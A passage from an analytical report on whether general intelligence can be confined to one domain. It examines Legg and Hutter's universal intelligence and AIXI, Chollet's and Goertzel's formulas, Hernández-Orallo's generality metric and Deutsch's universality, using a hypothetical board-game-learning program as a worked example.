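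By this measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. The board-game program would probably score poorly too, since it cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside board games. Legg and Hutter are not sure that humans would do especially well. They describe the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes sensory information, and they wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms would score higher.

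AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is the closest thing in this literature to an unlimited intelligence, but nobody can build it because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, finding the best action would take an impractical amount of computing.

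AIXI would also fail in some environments. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, pointing to each in turn, asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note only if the answer is yes. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes. But the man shoots any player who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

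In a more abstract example, being more careful would not help the player. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that look alike. In one environment, the left door leads to permanent reward and the right door to none. In another, the doors are reversed. A program could simulate either environment, but even an agent with infinite computing power can't be certain of success in both, because it can't know which one it is in. No intelligence can therefore always succeed in every environment.

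Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that giving an agent any goal already restricts its generality. A "universal goal" would not remove the restriction, because any actions that advanced some of the goals it contained would set back others. They conclude that the definition leaves out an earlier and more general kind of intelligence, which forms problems. Legg and Hutter's formula covers many goals, but an agent within it can never decide that a reward is not worth having.

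### Does the choice of reference machine bring back a restriction?

An environment may take a few bits to describe on one machine and many on another, so Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of reference machine. They point out that switching machines changes any environment's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which they regard as small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the formula, so with a 100-bit translator, its weights on the two machines could differ by a factor of up to 2^100.

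In sequence prediction, the choice of reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. They chose an arbitrary routine that a computer could follow, then constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but ends all rewards forever if it departs once. An AIXI based on that machine keeps to the routine unless its expected reward falls close to zero. While it does so, it cannot learn that departing would not end the rewards in its actual environment.

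The same construction undermines the intelligence score. According to Leike and Hutter, an AIXI that uses one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale that uses another. For any agent that a computer can run, there is also a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their example is an agent that does nothing, but the result also applies to the board-game program, so someone could give that program a nearly perfect score by choosing the right reference machine.

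Every computable environment keeps some weight on every reference machine, so the choice of machine does not literally restrict the formula's scope. But Leike and Hutter give an example in which a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, so all the others together can change a score by at most one thousandth. Because the reference machine determines how much each environment counts, choosing the machine can have nearly the same effect as choosing a domain.

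Defenders of the score can reply that rigged machines are unnatural and that nobody would choose one in good faith, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short translators, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard. Their rigged machine needs only short translators anyway. If AIXI departs from the routine only when its expected reward falls below one thousandth, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction grows with the complexity of the routine, and doing nothing is a very simple routine. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily different machines simulate one another, but his method turned out to have no solution.

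Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and suggests exploration methods that reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter note that one agent that explores more has to take actions it estimates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. More exploration improves the agent, but the formula that scores the agent still depends on the reference machine.

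Legg and Hutter's measure is still much broader than a test of board games or of paid human work. With many sensible reference machines, it would probably rank very different agents in the expected order, for example by placing a flexible learner above Deep Blue. But its standard of generality depends on human choices about which problems count most.

### Where human thinking fails

Chollet offers more direct evidence on whether humans are general than the limits of AIXI and all-purpose search methods do. People can quickly draw a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a page, although the general problem is hard for computers. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, performance fell sharply, and people did worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point.

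People's skill at navigating and at packing shapes also depends on the number of dimensions. It is excellent in two dimensions, considerably worse in three, and effectively absent in four or more. Chollet attributes this to people's reliance on perception, which draws on brain systems that evolved for navigating a flat landscape. Other tasks are hard for people because they overload memory, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally, or because they require planning more than a few years ahead.

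In his view, human intelligence is general in the same limited sense as physical fitness. If researchers gave many people a set of physical tests, including a sprint, a marathon, a swim and basketball throws, those who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. This would suggest a general factor of physical fitness, like the g factor in intelligence tests. But even the fittest person could not survive unaided on the surface of Venus or in interstellar space. The general factor summarizes performance on tests that humans designed for humans, so it cannot show that human ability extends to everything else.

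Chollet notes that human bodies, which evolved for running in the East African savanna, can also climb Everest and swim the English Channel. Human minds likewise learned to play the piano and solve equations, though evolution had not specifically prepared them for either. He argues that evolution favors adaptability, which often extends well beyond the problems that produced it. He therefore sees humans as highly specialized or remarkably general, depending on the range of tasks used for comparison.

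These failures concern people working without much help. A person who is bad at guessing the longest route can learn the farthest-point rule and apply it with a ruler. Mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes that they cannot picture. People who believe human generality is unlimited base their case on slow methods like these.

### The brain as a universal computer

Hassabis appeals to Turing machines in his reply to LeCun. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains the other machine's table. A person with a pencil, an eraser and unlimited paper can also follow any such table, so a person can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

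But a machine that can run any program cannot necessarily find the program it needs. An old home computer with enough extra memory could run any program in existence, yet it learns nothing unless someone loads a program that learns. The board-game program also runs on a universal computer, and that does not help it sort mail. Turing's result alone therefore gives no reason to call brains general and the board-game program narrow. To make that distinction, Hassabis also needs his claim that a general system could in theory learn anything computable.

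Taken literally, that claim is false of any learner that is a computer program. Suppose a program reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. A computer can run a copy of the program at each step and write down the opposite of its prediction. The program will get every digit of the resulting string wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this form in 1963. If human brains work by computation, a string of this kind exists for every human too.

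Hassabis could reasonably answer that nobody is likely to encounter a string tailored to defeat them, and that he said only that brains approximate a universal learner. But he would then be accepting that a general system may fail at some computable tasks.

Real limits on time, memory and data exclude far more. Someone who carried out one step of a computation every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. A single modern processor core can do that many simple operations in about a second. To see the limits on memory and data, suppose a learner must learn an arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to every possible set of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. Storing the rule takes 2^60 bits, or about 144 million gigabytes. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so the learner would also have to see every case before it knew the rule.

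When Goldfeder and colleagues cite such limits against Hassabis, they count all functions equally, an assumption that Chollet rejects in the no free lunch theorem. Nearly all the functions that people cannot learn are enormous tables with no pattern to understand, so failing to learn them is a poor reason to call humans specialized. Chollet's examples are better evidence, because four-dimensional puzzles and longest-route problems have structure that a simple program can exploit.

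### Deutsch's jump to universality

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch defends human generality in a different way. He argues that a small change can suddenly give a gradually improving system an unlimited range, which he calls a jump to universality. Number systems are one of his examples. Roman numerals need more and more symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number once a digit's value depends on its position. Computers made a similar jump when engineers moved from machines for particular calculations to machines that could run any program.

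Deutsch thinks that people made such a jump when they became able to create explanations. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they could come to understand anything that can be understood. Slow thinking and poor memory do not count against this, because people can compensate with writing, computers and other tools. He argues that if people could not understand something even with such help, it would be inexplicable, and that believing in inexplicable things amounts to believing in the supernatural.

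If LeCun is right that no intelligence is general, then no general intelligence can be limited to one domain. Deutsch's argument would also rule out such an intelligence, because if anything that can create new explanations can create them about every subject, a system is either universal or narrow. On this view, the board-game program would be narrow no matter how many games it learned, because it cannot explain anything. If its engineers gave it the ability to work out and explain why strategies succeed, it would become a universal explainer, and only a lack of information about the rest of the world would limit it to board games.

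Deutsch's own examples weaken this conclusion. Positional numerals can represent any whole number but are useless for writing a letter, and an alphabet that can spell any word in a language cannot record a taste. Each jump gave unlimited range within only one domain. The board-game program made a similar jump when its engineers replaced the rules of one game with a component that can read the rules of any game. To exclude the program, Deutsch would need to show that explanation, unlike writing numbers, cannot be confined to one domain. That may be true, since explanations in one field often borrow from another, but the other jumps do not establish it.

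Computer science also offers clear cases between narrow and universal. In one kind of programming language, a program can repeat an instruction only if it first fixes the number of repetitions. Programs in this language can do arithmetic, sort lists, find prime numbers and, given enough time, find the best move in chess. The language can express infinitely many programs, but logicians have proved that it cannot compute everything an ordinary language can. Adding one instruction, "repeat until done", makes it universal. This fits Deutsch's idea that a small change can produce a jump to universality, but it also shows that a system can have an unlimited number of abilities and still not be universal.

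Even if Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, universality does not determine what a particular person can achieve. A universal explainer who needs a thousand years to understand a theory will die without understanding it. One without relevant observations may be unable to choose between two good explanations. A system's range can therefore be much larger with unlimited time, memory and data than it is in practice, and two universal systems can differ enormously in what they learn.

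Deutsch's point about tools identifies an important difference between people and the board-game program. People can widen their own range by inventing algebra or building a computer. Chollet accepts that humanity as a whole, or a person with outside resources, is more general than a person alone, though he considers the improvement incremental and still short of universality. The board-game program cannot do anything comparable to get beyond board games. A critic could fairly call people general and the program narrow because only people can extend their range, but would have to show that the word "general" requires that ability.

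## Can generality be defined and measured inside one domain?

Some definitions of generality and intelligence let whoever applies them choose the set of tasks. Anyone can therefore choose board games and use the definition to score a board-game program.

The simplest of these definitions ranks agents by level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a range from agents built for specific tasks to agents that can shift between domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate such agents, lists their five levels. An agent at level 2, "task domain mastery", has mastered a set of closely related tasks that share a structure and a type of objective, such as board games. Only an agent at level 5, the fully general system, covers every human cognitive task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the framework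 by Morris and colleagues because it has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general.

On this ladder, the board-game program ranks above Deep Blue and far below a person, and we don't have to decide whether it is simply general or not. But the levels describe what an agent has already mastered, so the program would start at the bottom and move up as it learned.

### Degrees of generalization

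Chollet has a scale that applies to learning. He defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes two kinds by whose earlier experience counts. If a program succeeds at shogi without having encountered it before, but its engineers tuned it for the game, Chollet calls this "system-centric" generalization. "Developer-aware" generalization requires that the task be new to both the program and its engineers.

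A program that plays noughts and crosses by exhaustive search is at the bottom of Chollet's scale. It does not generalize, because nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, as when software trained on photographs of cats and dogs classifies photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet compares it to human-level ability in "a single broad activity domain" and gives driving and household tasks as examples. A robot would show it by walking into a stranger's kitchen and making a cup of coffee. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this level. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks, in domains nobody specified, that share only abstract features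 with anything the system has encountered.

Broad generalization is close to what this report calls domain-restricted general intelligence, but Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalization. He matches his scale to psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory or spatial reasoning in the middle, and skills at particular tasks at the bottom. Generalization across one domain corresponds to a broad ability, so in his terms the board-game program is at best "flexible".

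The board-game program may not be general even within its own domain, because it receives the complete rules before it starts and nothing that happens during play can fall outside them. A driver, by contrast, has to cope with a mattress on the motorway, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may find no kettle. The program's defenders can answer that it faces the unexpected earlier, when someone gives it a game its engineers never imagined.

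### Chollet's formula

Chollet also gives a formula for intelligence that includes the scope as an explicit term. He attributes intelligence only to the thing that learns, not to what it produces. An "intelligent system" takes in situations and feedback during training and writes a "skill program" for the task. At test time, the skill program is frozen and scored on new situations. For the board-game program, the learner is the intelligent system, and the chess player it has produced by the end of the day is the skill program.

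Chollet's definition can be written as follows:

Intelligence over a scope = average, over every task T in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ Prob(C) × GD / (P + E)

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to level θ. Prob(C) is the chance that training goes that way, and the sum runs over all such curricula.
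- GD is the task's generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training, also from 0 to 1.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of an environment. For P, he takes the shortest program that solves the task and measures what share of it could be derived from the system as its builders left it. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts, so including a cookbook in a chess learner barely raises P. For E, he adds up what each step of training contributes toward the solution, so repetition doesn't count. If a learner has absorbed everything useful after ten rounds, ninety more rounds of the same training leave E unchanged.

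Generalization difficulty measures how much of the solution is missing from the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labeled "true" or "false". The training points are −0.75, which is "false", and 0.15, which is "true", so the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet concludes that being ready for new situations requires information that seems useless for handling the old ones.

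To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose ω and θ are 1 for every task and training always succeeds in the same way. A learner with P = 0.1, E = 0.3 and GD = 0.6 scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. Another learner, whose engineers built in most of the solution, has P = 0.8, E = 0.1 and GD = 0.1. It scores about 0.11, although both learners reach the same skill. The cabinet of ten thousand hand-written games has P = 1 for every game, which leaves nothing to generalize, so its GD and score are both 0.

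If a system can never learn some task, no curriculum leads to success and the task adds 0 to the average. A learner that scores 1.5 on every board game scores 1.5 over the scope of board games. If three quarters of the tasks in a scope lie outside board games and the learner can never learn them, it scores 0.375 over that scope. Both scores are correct for their scopes. The contradiction that Goldfeder and colleagues allege against Chollet does not arise in the formula, because every intelligence score it gives is relative to a scope.

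The evaluator has to fix the scope before looking at the results. Chollet also describes a system's own scope, which contains every valued task that the system can learn well enough. If each system's score were averaged over its own scope, the tasks it failed to learn would not count, and a system that could learn only one game, but very well, might score higher than a person.

With real values for board games, the formula may give an implausible result. A short program can in principle play chess perfectly by exhaustive search. Chollet's program lengths ignore running time, so this hopelessly slow program, or one equally short, may well be the shortest solution. Once training has covered enough positions, it is probably also the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. The two programs are then the same, so GD and the learner's score are both 0. On a strict reading, a machine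 that taught itself chess, Go and shogi from their rules would show no intelligence over board games.

Chollet says that his formula counts only how efficiently a system uses information, and he mentions computing time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. For games with complete rules, the difficulty lies almost entirely in the computing. To score the board-game program sensibly, an evaluator would have to add a measure of computational efficiency, which Chollet does not specify.

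### Goertzel's weights

Goertzel replaced the fixed weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence with ones that the evaluator chooses. According to Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, people and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialization to particular goals and environments, and he wanted a definition that fits them. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the result, which he calls pragmatic general intelligence:

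Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V

- π is the agent, μ an environment and g a goal. The sum runs over all environments, goals and stretches of time.
- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over the stretch of time in question and 0 if it does not. Judging a plan to win at Go after one move would make little sense.
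- V is how far the agent can be expected to achieve the goal in that time.

All the weight can go to one domain, such as board games. For example, chess could get 0.5, Go 0.3 and shogi 0.2, with winning as the only goal. If the board-game program achieves 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on them, its pragmatic general intelligence is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81. Its failure at sorting mail doesn't affect the score, because that task has a weight of zero. If half the weight moves to tasks outside board games, all of which the program fails, the score drops to 0.405.

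An evaluator could just as well give chess a weight of 1. Deep Blue, which can only play chess, would then score close to the maximum for "pragmatic general intelligence". A high score means that the agent does well on whatever the evaluator gave weight to, so the word "general" does not guarantee breadth.

Goertzel adds an "efficient" version that divides each result by the computing resources the agent used. An agent that achieves 0.8 with four units of resources scores 0.2, and one that achieves 0.6 with two units scores 0.3. This version penalizes the use of computation, which Chollet's formula does not. It would also give exhaustive search at chess a score of practically zero, as it should.

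### Does intelligence belong to the agent at all?

For both Chollet and Goertzel, the evaluator chooses the scope when measuring an agent. Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence* and treat the agent's surroundings as part of what has the intelligence. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a property, like fragility, that shows itself under certain conditions. They argue that an agent alone does not have this disposition, because its performance generally changes when its context does. They instead attribute intelligence to the "agent-in-context", where the context may include tools, language and other agents.

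Their model is a lamp circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a socket, which is disposed to light any bulb screwed into it. They consider each part alone and each pair, and find that none would light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit. By the same reasoning, they infer that intelligence belongs to the agent and context together. They conclude that it is specific to contexts and tasks and cannot be compared across agents on one scale.

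This view suits the board-game program in one respect. In the version where only the rule reader is specific to board games, Barack and Jaegle would treat the learner with that reader as one system and the learner with a different reader as another, so the question of what the learner "really" has does not arise. Intelligence would normally be restricted to a domain, and human intelligence would be bound to contexts too.

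The lamp example also raises an objection. Barack and Jaegle accept that the wire by itself is disposed to conduct current, although it does so only when someone connects it to a source. A part can evidently have a disposition that shows only when other parts are present. Similarly, the learner could by itself be disposed to master board games when someone supplies the rules. Which description is better depends on how the disposition is worded, and the circuit gives no reason to prefer the wording that attributes intelligence to the whole system.

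Barack and Jaegle's claim about comparison is a bigger problem for the formulas. Chollet's average makes sense only if success at Go and success at driving can be measured on one scale. He uses ω to create that scale, but he calls ω subjective, so the evaluator chooses the scale. Barack and Jaegle could accept the arithmetic and still deny that it measures anything in the agent.

### Breadth in bits

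Because a high score on pragmatic general intelligence can come from a single task, Goertzel needed a separate measure of breadth. He wanted it to draw a rigorous line between general and narrow AI. His "intellectual breadth" takes the agent's competence in each context, multiplies it by the context's weight, and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. (A context here is an environment together with a goal and a stretch of time.) Breadth is the entropy of those shares:

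H = −Σ p × log2 p, where p is each context's share

Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If an agent is equally competent at eight equally weighted board games, each game's share of its competence is 1/8, and its breadth, measured as entropy, is log2 8, or 3 bits. If it can play only chess, that share is 1 and its breadth is 0. Entropy can therefore distinguish a general game player from a chess machine within the domain of board games.

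An agent that is equally competent at eight tasks from unrelated fields, such as chess, driving, cooking, translation, surgery, plumbing, tax law and singing, also scores 3 bits, because the formula has no term for how much the tasks differ. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. Splitting each of the eight board games into four variants, with different board sizes or time limits, creates 32 contexts and raises the breadth to 5 bits, even though the agent has learned nothing new. Giving each variant a quarter of the original weight does not prevent this increase, because the formula converts the weights to shares of the total.

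Ecologists have had the same difficulty with biodiversity. An island with eight species of beetle gets the same entropy as one with a beetle, a frog, a fern and five other unrelated species. Some of their formulas therefore include a table of how similar each pair of species is. An evaluator could use such a table to treat the four variants of each game as identical, and the 32 contexts would again count as eight, or 3 bits. If the table also rated the board games as similar to one another, they would score lower than the eight unrelated tasks. But the evaluator would have to choose the similarity values, and most of the disagreement about what a domain is would become disagreement about those values.

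Goertzel writes that breadth is "largely orthogonal" to how capable an agent is. For example, an agent with a competence of 0.01 in each of eight games has a breadth of 3 bits, the same as a champion at all eight. An agent can also lose breadth by improving. If it starts at 0.1 in every game and raises its chess to 1 while the other seven stay the same, its breadth falls from 3 bits to about 2.1, even though it is no less able to deal with a variety of games.

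Failures outside the domain do not affect breadth. Tasks at which the agent has no competence get a share of zero and add nothing, so the board-game program has a breadth of 3 bits whether the evaluator considers eight contexts or eight million. The gap appears only when those 3 bits are compared with the maximum possible, which is 3 bits for eight equally weighted contexts and about 23 for eight million.

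### Generality up to a level of difficulty

Other researchers think breadth can't be assessed without knowing how hard the tasks are. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate this with calculators. People would not consider a calculator very general if it could multiply only even numbers, because it would fail on a whole class of easy problems. They do consider an ordinary pocket calculator general for multiplication, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, because it fails only on harder problems.

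They therefore look at each level of difficulty separately. A system is selective at a level if it passes some tasks there and fails others. When tasks are scored pass or fail, the variance at a level is the share passed times the share failed, which is 0 when the system passes or fails them all and 0.25 when it passes half. Generality is 1 divided by the sum of these variances. A system that passes everything up to some level and nothing above it has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite.

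This formula has a hole. A system that fails all the easy tasks and passes all the hard ones also has no variance at any level. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, repaired it by plotting the share of tasks that an agent solves against their difficulty. The area under the curve, Ψ, is the agent's capability. They then multiply each point on the curve by its difficulty and take the area again, which gives M. From these they obtain the spread and its inverse, generality:

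S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond has a Ψ of 2 and an M of 2, so S is √(4 − 4) = 0 and generality is again infinite. An agent that solves only the tasks between difficulties 2 and 3 has a Ψ of 1, an M of 2.5 and an S of 2. Its generality is 0.5, the lowest possible for an agent of that capability on a difficulty scale that ends at 3.

Suppose the board-game program solves every board-game task at difficulties 1 and 2 and none at difficulty 3. (In the 2021 formula, these levels become the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.) An evaluator then adds tasks from other domains, spread evenly over the three levels, and the program fails all of them.

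| Failed outside tasks for each board-game task | Capability, Ψ | Generality, 2018 formula | Generality, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.15 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 50.5 | 5.03 |

The first step makes sense, because the program is perfectly general over board games up to its limit but selective over a wider range of tasks. But as more outside tasks are added, generality rises again under both formulas, because failing at everything is as uniform as succeeding at everything. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that a system that is always wrong has "perfect regularity". Their simpler measure of regularity ignores difficulty, but generality has the same problem.

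Splitting games into variants also raises the generality score. The second row has equal numbers of inside and outside tasks. If we replace each board-game task in it with four variants that the program can solve, the program solves 80% of the tasks at the two lower levels, and its generality on the 2021 formula rises from 1 to 1.25. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn evaluators that many small variations of one problem distort the measure of generality in particular, because they form clusters in which an agent can specialize.

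Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have two defenses against the rise in the last rows. The first is that they never meant generality to be read without capability, which is almost zero in the last row. The second is a normalized score that runs from −1 to +1 and compares an agent's spread with the spreads that are possible at its level of capability. An agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty scores 0. With difficulty ending at 3, the program's scores in the four rows are about 1, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.58. These scores fall as they should, but they never go below 0.57 however many outside tasks the program fails. An evaluator can also make a system look more general by adding tasks that are too hard for every system. If difficulty ran to 10, with no system solving anything above 2, the program in the second row would score 0.94 instead of 0.71.

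Measuring generality also requires rating how hard each task is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow the rating to be based either on the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the amount that has to be held in memory, or on which agents succeed at it. The second kind of rating depends on which agents are tested. The 2018 study covered 49 Atari video games and about 40 learning methods. The researchers removed seven games at which no method reached human level and one at which every method did, because their statistical model could not rate games on which every method had the same result. If every agent were a board-game program, the same procedure would remove mail sorting, cooking and translation, and the programs would appear perfectly general.

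### Measuring generality in mazes and letter series

These weaknesses appear mainly when a test mixes tasks from inside a domain with tasks from outside it. The measure has already produced informative results within a single domain, since nearly all the tests in the 2021 study use only one kind of task.

In one of them, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, choosing routes to collect as many dots as possible. Their average normalized generality was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones, perhaps because they used a trick that happened to suit some layouts. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so people who solved more mazes were about as consistent as the rest.

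The letter-series test, in which participants continue or complete a sequence of letters, is more revealing. Forty-eight people and 12 computer programs took it. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions (sequences with a constant step), were among the most capable participants but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed this pattern but missed simple series that followed another.

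Continuing letter series is a much smaller field than board games, but a program can still be a specialist within it. The description "general at letter series" therefore distinguishes many of the people in the test from two strong programs, regardless of whether any of them can do things outside that field, such as drive.

The video-game results support the same conclusion. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found no clear correlation between ability and generality among the Atari methods (−0.16) or among 23 programs from a 2015 competition on two-dimensional games (−0.03). They took this as reassurance that progress on these games had not made programs less general. A rising average score could not have shown this, because a program can raise its average by concentrating on one large family of games.

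### Dropping "intelligence" and keeping "generality"

One could take these measures as a reason to stop talking about intelligence, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* for the evaluation of large language models. They compared scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles Chollet designed as a test of general intelligence, with scores from a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that did best on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones people preferred, and high puzzle scores did not translate into reliable performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text.

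They identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They want to keep only the first, which they call generality. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks that the evaluator specifies.

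In their illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes for all three sports and succeeds. Another focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The last assumes that the robot needs some underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The story is not quite fair to the last engineer, because the successful robot is supposed to have learned a representation that transfers flexibly across the three sports, and a believer in athletic intelligence would say that the term means just such a representation.

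The example supports the idea of domain-restricted generality, because its whole "task environment" consists of three sports. If a robot can be general over those, a program can be general over board games. Dhar and colleagues also offer a theorem that testing on many tasks reduces the uncertainty about performance on further tasks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number tested. The theorem applies to tasks from the same distribution, so results on a hundred board games would help predict performance on another board game, but not on a task involving mail.

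Unlike Chollet's formula, their proposal does not distinguish a learner that has mastered ten thousand games from a cabinet that holds ten thousand programs, as long as the test stays within those games, because both have the same expected performance. To separate the two, they would have to include unfamiliar games in the distribution. They could do this, since they want evaluations to add new tasks as they appear.

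They also recognize that an average doesn't show whether a system fails on easy tasks or hard ones, so they add a measure of spread, which they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But the formula they print is different from the 2021 original. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, which penalizes capability. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets a generality of about 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can. Under the 2021 formula, both would be perfectly general. This error doesn't undermine the case for measuring generality, but an evaluator should use the 2021 formula.

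### Any set of tasks will do

Defining general intelligence relative to a set of tasks answers the objection that domain-restricted general intelligence is self-contradictory. Take a set of tasks and a wider set that contains it. A system has domain-restricted general intelligence if it can learn any task in the smaller set and almost none of the other tasks in the wider set. These requirements apply to different tasks, so they cannot conflict.

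A toy example proves that a system can be general within one domain. Suppose a panel has a red lamp, a blue lamp and two buttons. Each task specifies which button is correct when each lamp is on, so there are four possible tasks. A device that tries the buttons and remembers which were correct can learn all four, but it cannot learn anything that needs a third button. This description is complete and the device would be easy to build, so nothing in the description is contradictory.

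No formula can settle whether the device should be called generally intelligent, and researchers who have proposed formulas disagree about the term. Chollet reserves "general intelligence" for systems that work across domains. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call a calculator general for multiplication. Goertzel would give the device a full score for pragmatic general intelligence if the lamps and buttons were given all the weight, though he might well think that weighting silly.

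The formulas also place no restriction on which tasks go into the set. An agent equally good at backgammon, baking, bookkeeping and brain surgery, four tasks whose English names begin with B, has a breadth of 2 bits over them. If it solved every task beginning with B up to some difficulty and none above, its generality over those tasks would be infinite. These calculations are as valid as the ones for board games. Most people would say that board games form a domain and that tasks beginning with B do not, but none of the formulas includes a criterion for that distinction.

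## What makes a set of tasks a single domain?

If any set of tasks may count as a domain, every learner is generally intelligent in the domain of tasks it can learn. The phrase "domain-restricted general intelligence" is then uninformative. Defenders of the idea need a criterion by which board games form a single domain but tasks whose names begin with B do not.

Psychologists disagree about whether the human mind is one all-purpose device or many special ones, so they have looked for a reason to count a set of tasks as a single domain. They have divided tasks by subject matter, by the inputs a mental mechanism accepts, by the problem the mechanism evolved to solve, and by how strongly people's test scores correlate.

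### Subject matter

Schools and libraries group tasks by subject, but tasks in the same subject can require different abilities. Chess includes playing the game, writing a newspaper column about it, and teaching it to a child. The board-game program can do only the first. One method can also work in many subjects. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, note that Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities from evidence, works equally well for diagnosing a patient and playing baccarat.

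Subject matter does not predict which abilities a task requires, since two questions about the same picture can require different ones. Cosmides and Tooby describe a test in which a child sees a cartoon character, Charlie, looking at one of four sweets. When asked which sweet Charlie wants, a typical three-year-old points to the one he is looking at. They report that autistic people answer at random, although they can say which sweet he is looking at. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are good at inferring what other people think but have trouble learning simple spatial tasks.

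### What a mechanism accepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a stricter boundary in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He argued that perception and language depend on modules, mechanisms that work quickly and automatically on one kind of input. Fodor distinguished a module's domain, the range of questions it answers, from the range of information it can use to answer them. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the viewer knows.

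On this approach, the board-game program's domain is every task whose rules its rule reader can accept. Anyone can check whether a task belongs by giving the program a file of its rules, but the domain may include tasks that nobody would ordinarily call board games. For example, someone could describe a delivery round as a one-player game in which the van is a piece, the streets are squares, and the player wins by reaching every house within sixty moves. If the rule reader accepts the file, the program may learn to plan deliveries.

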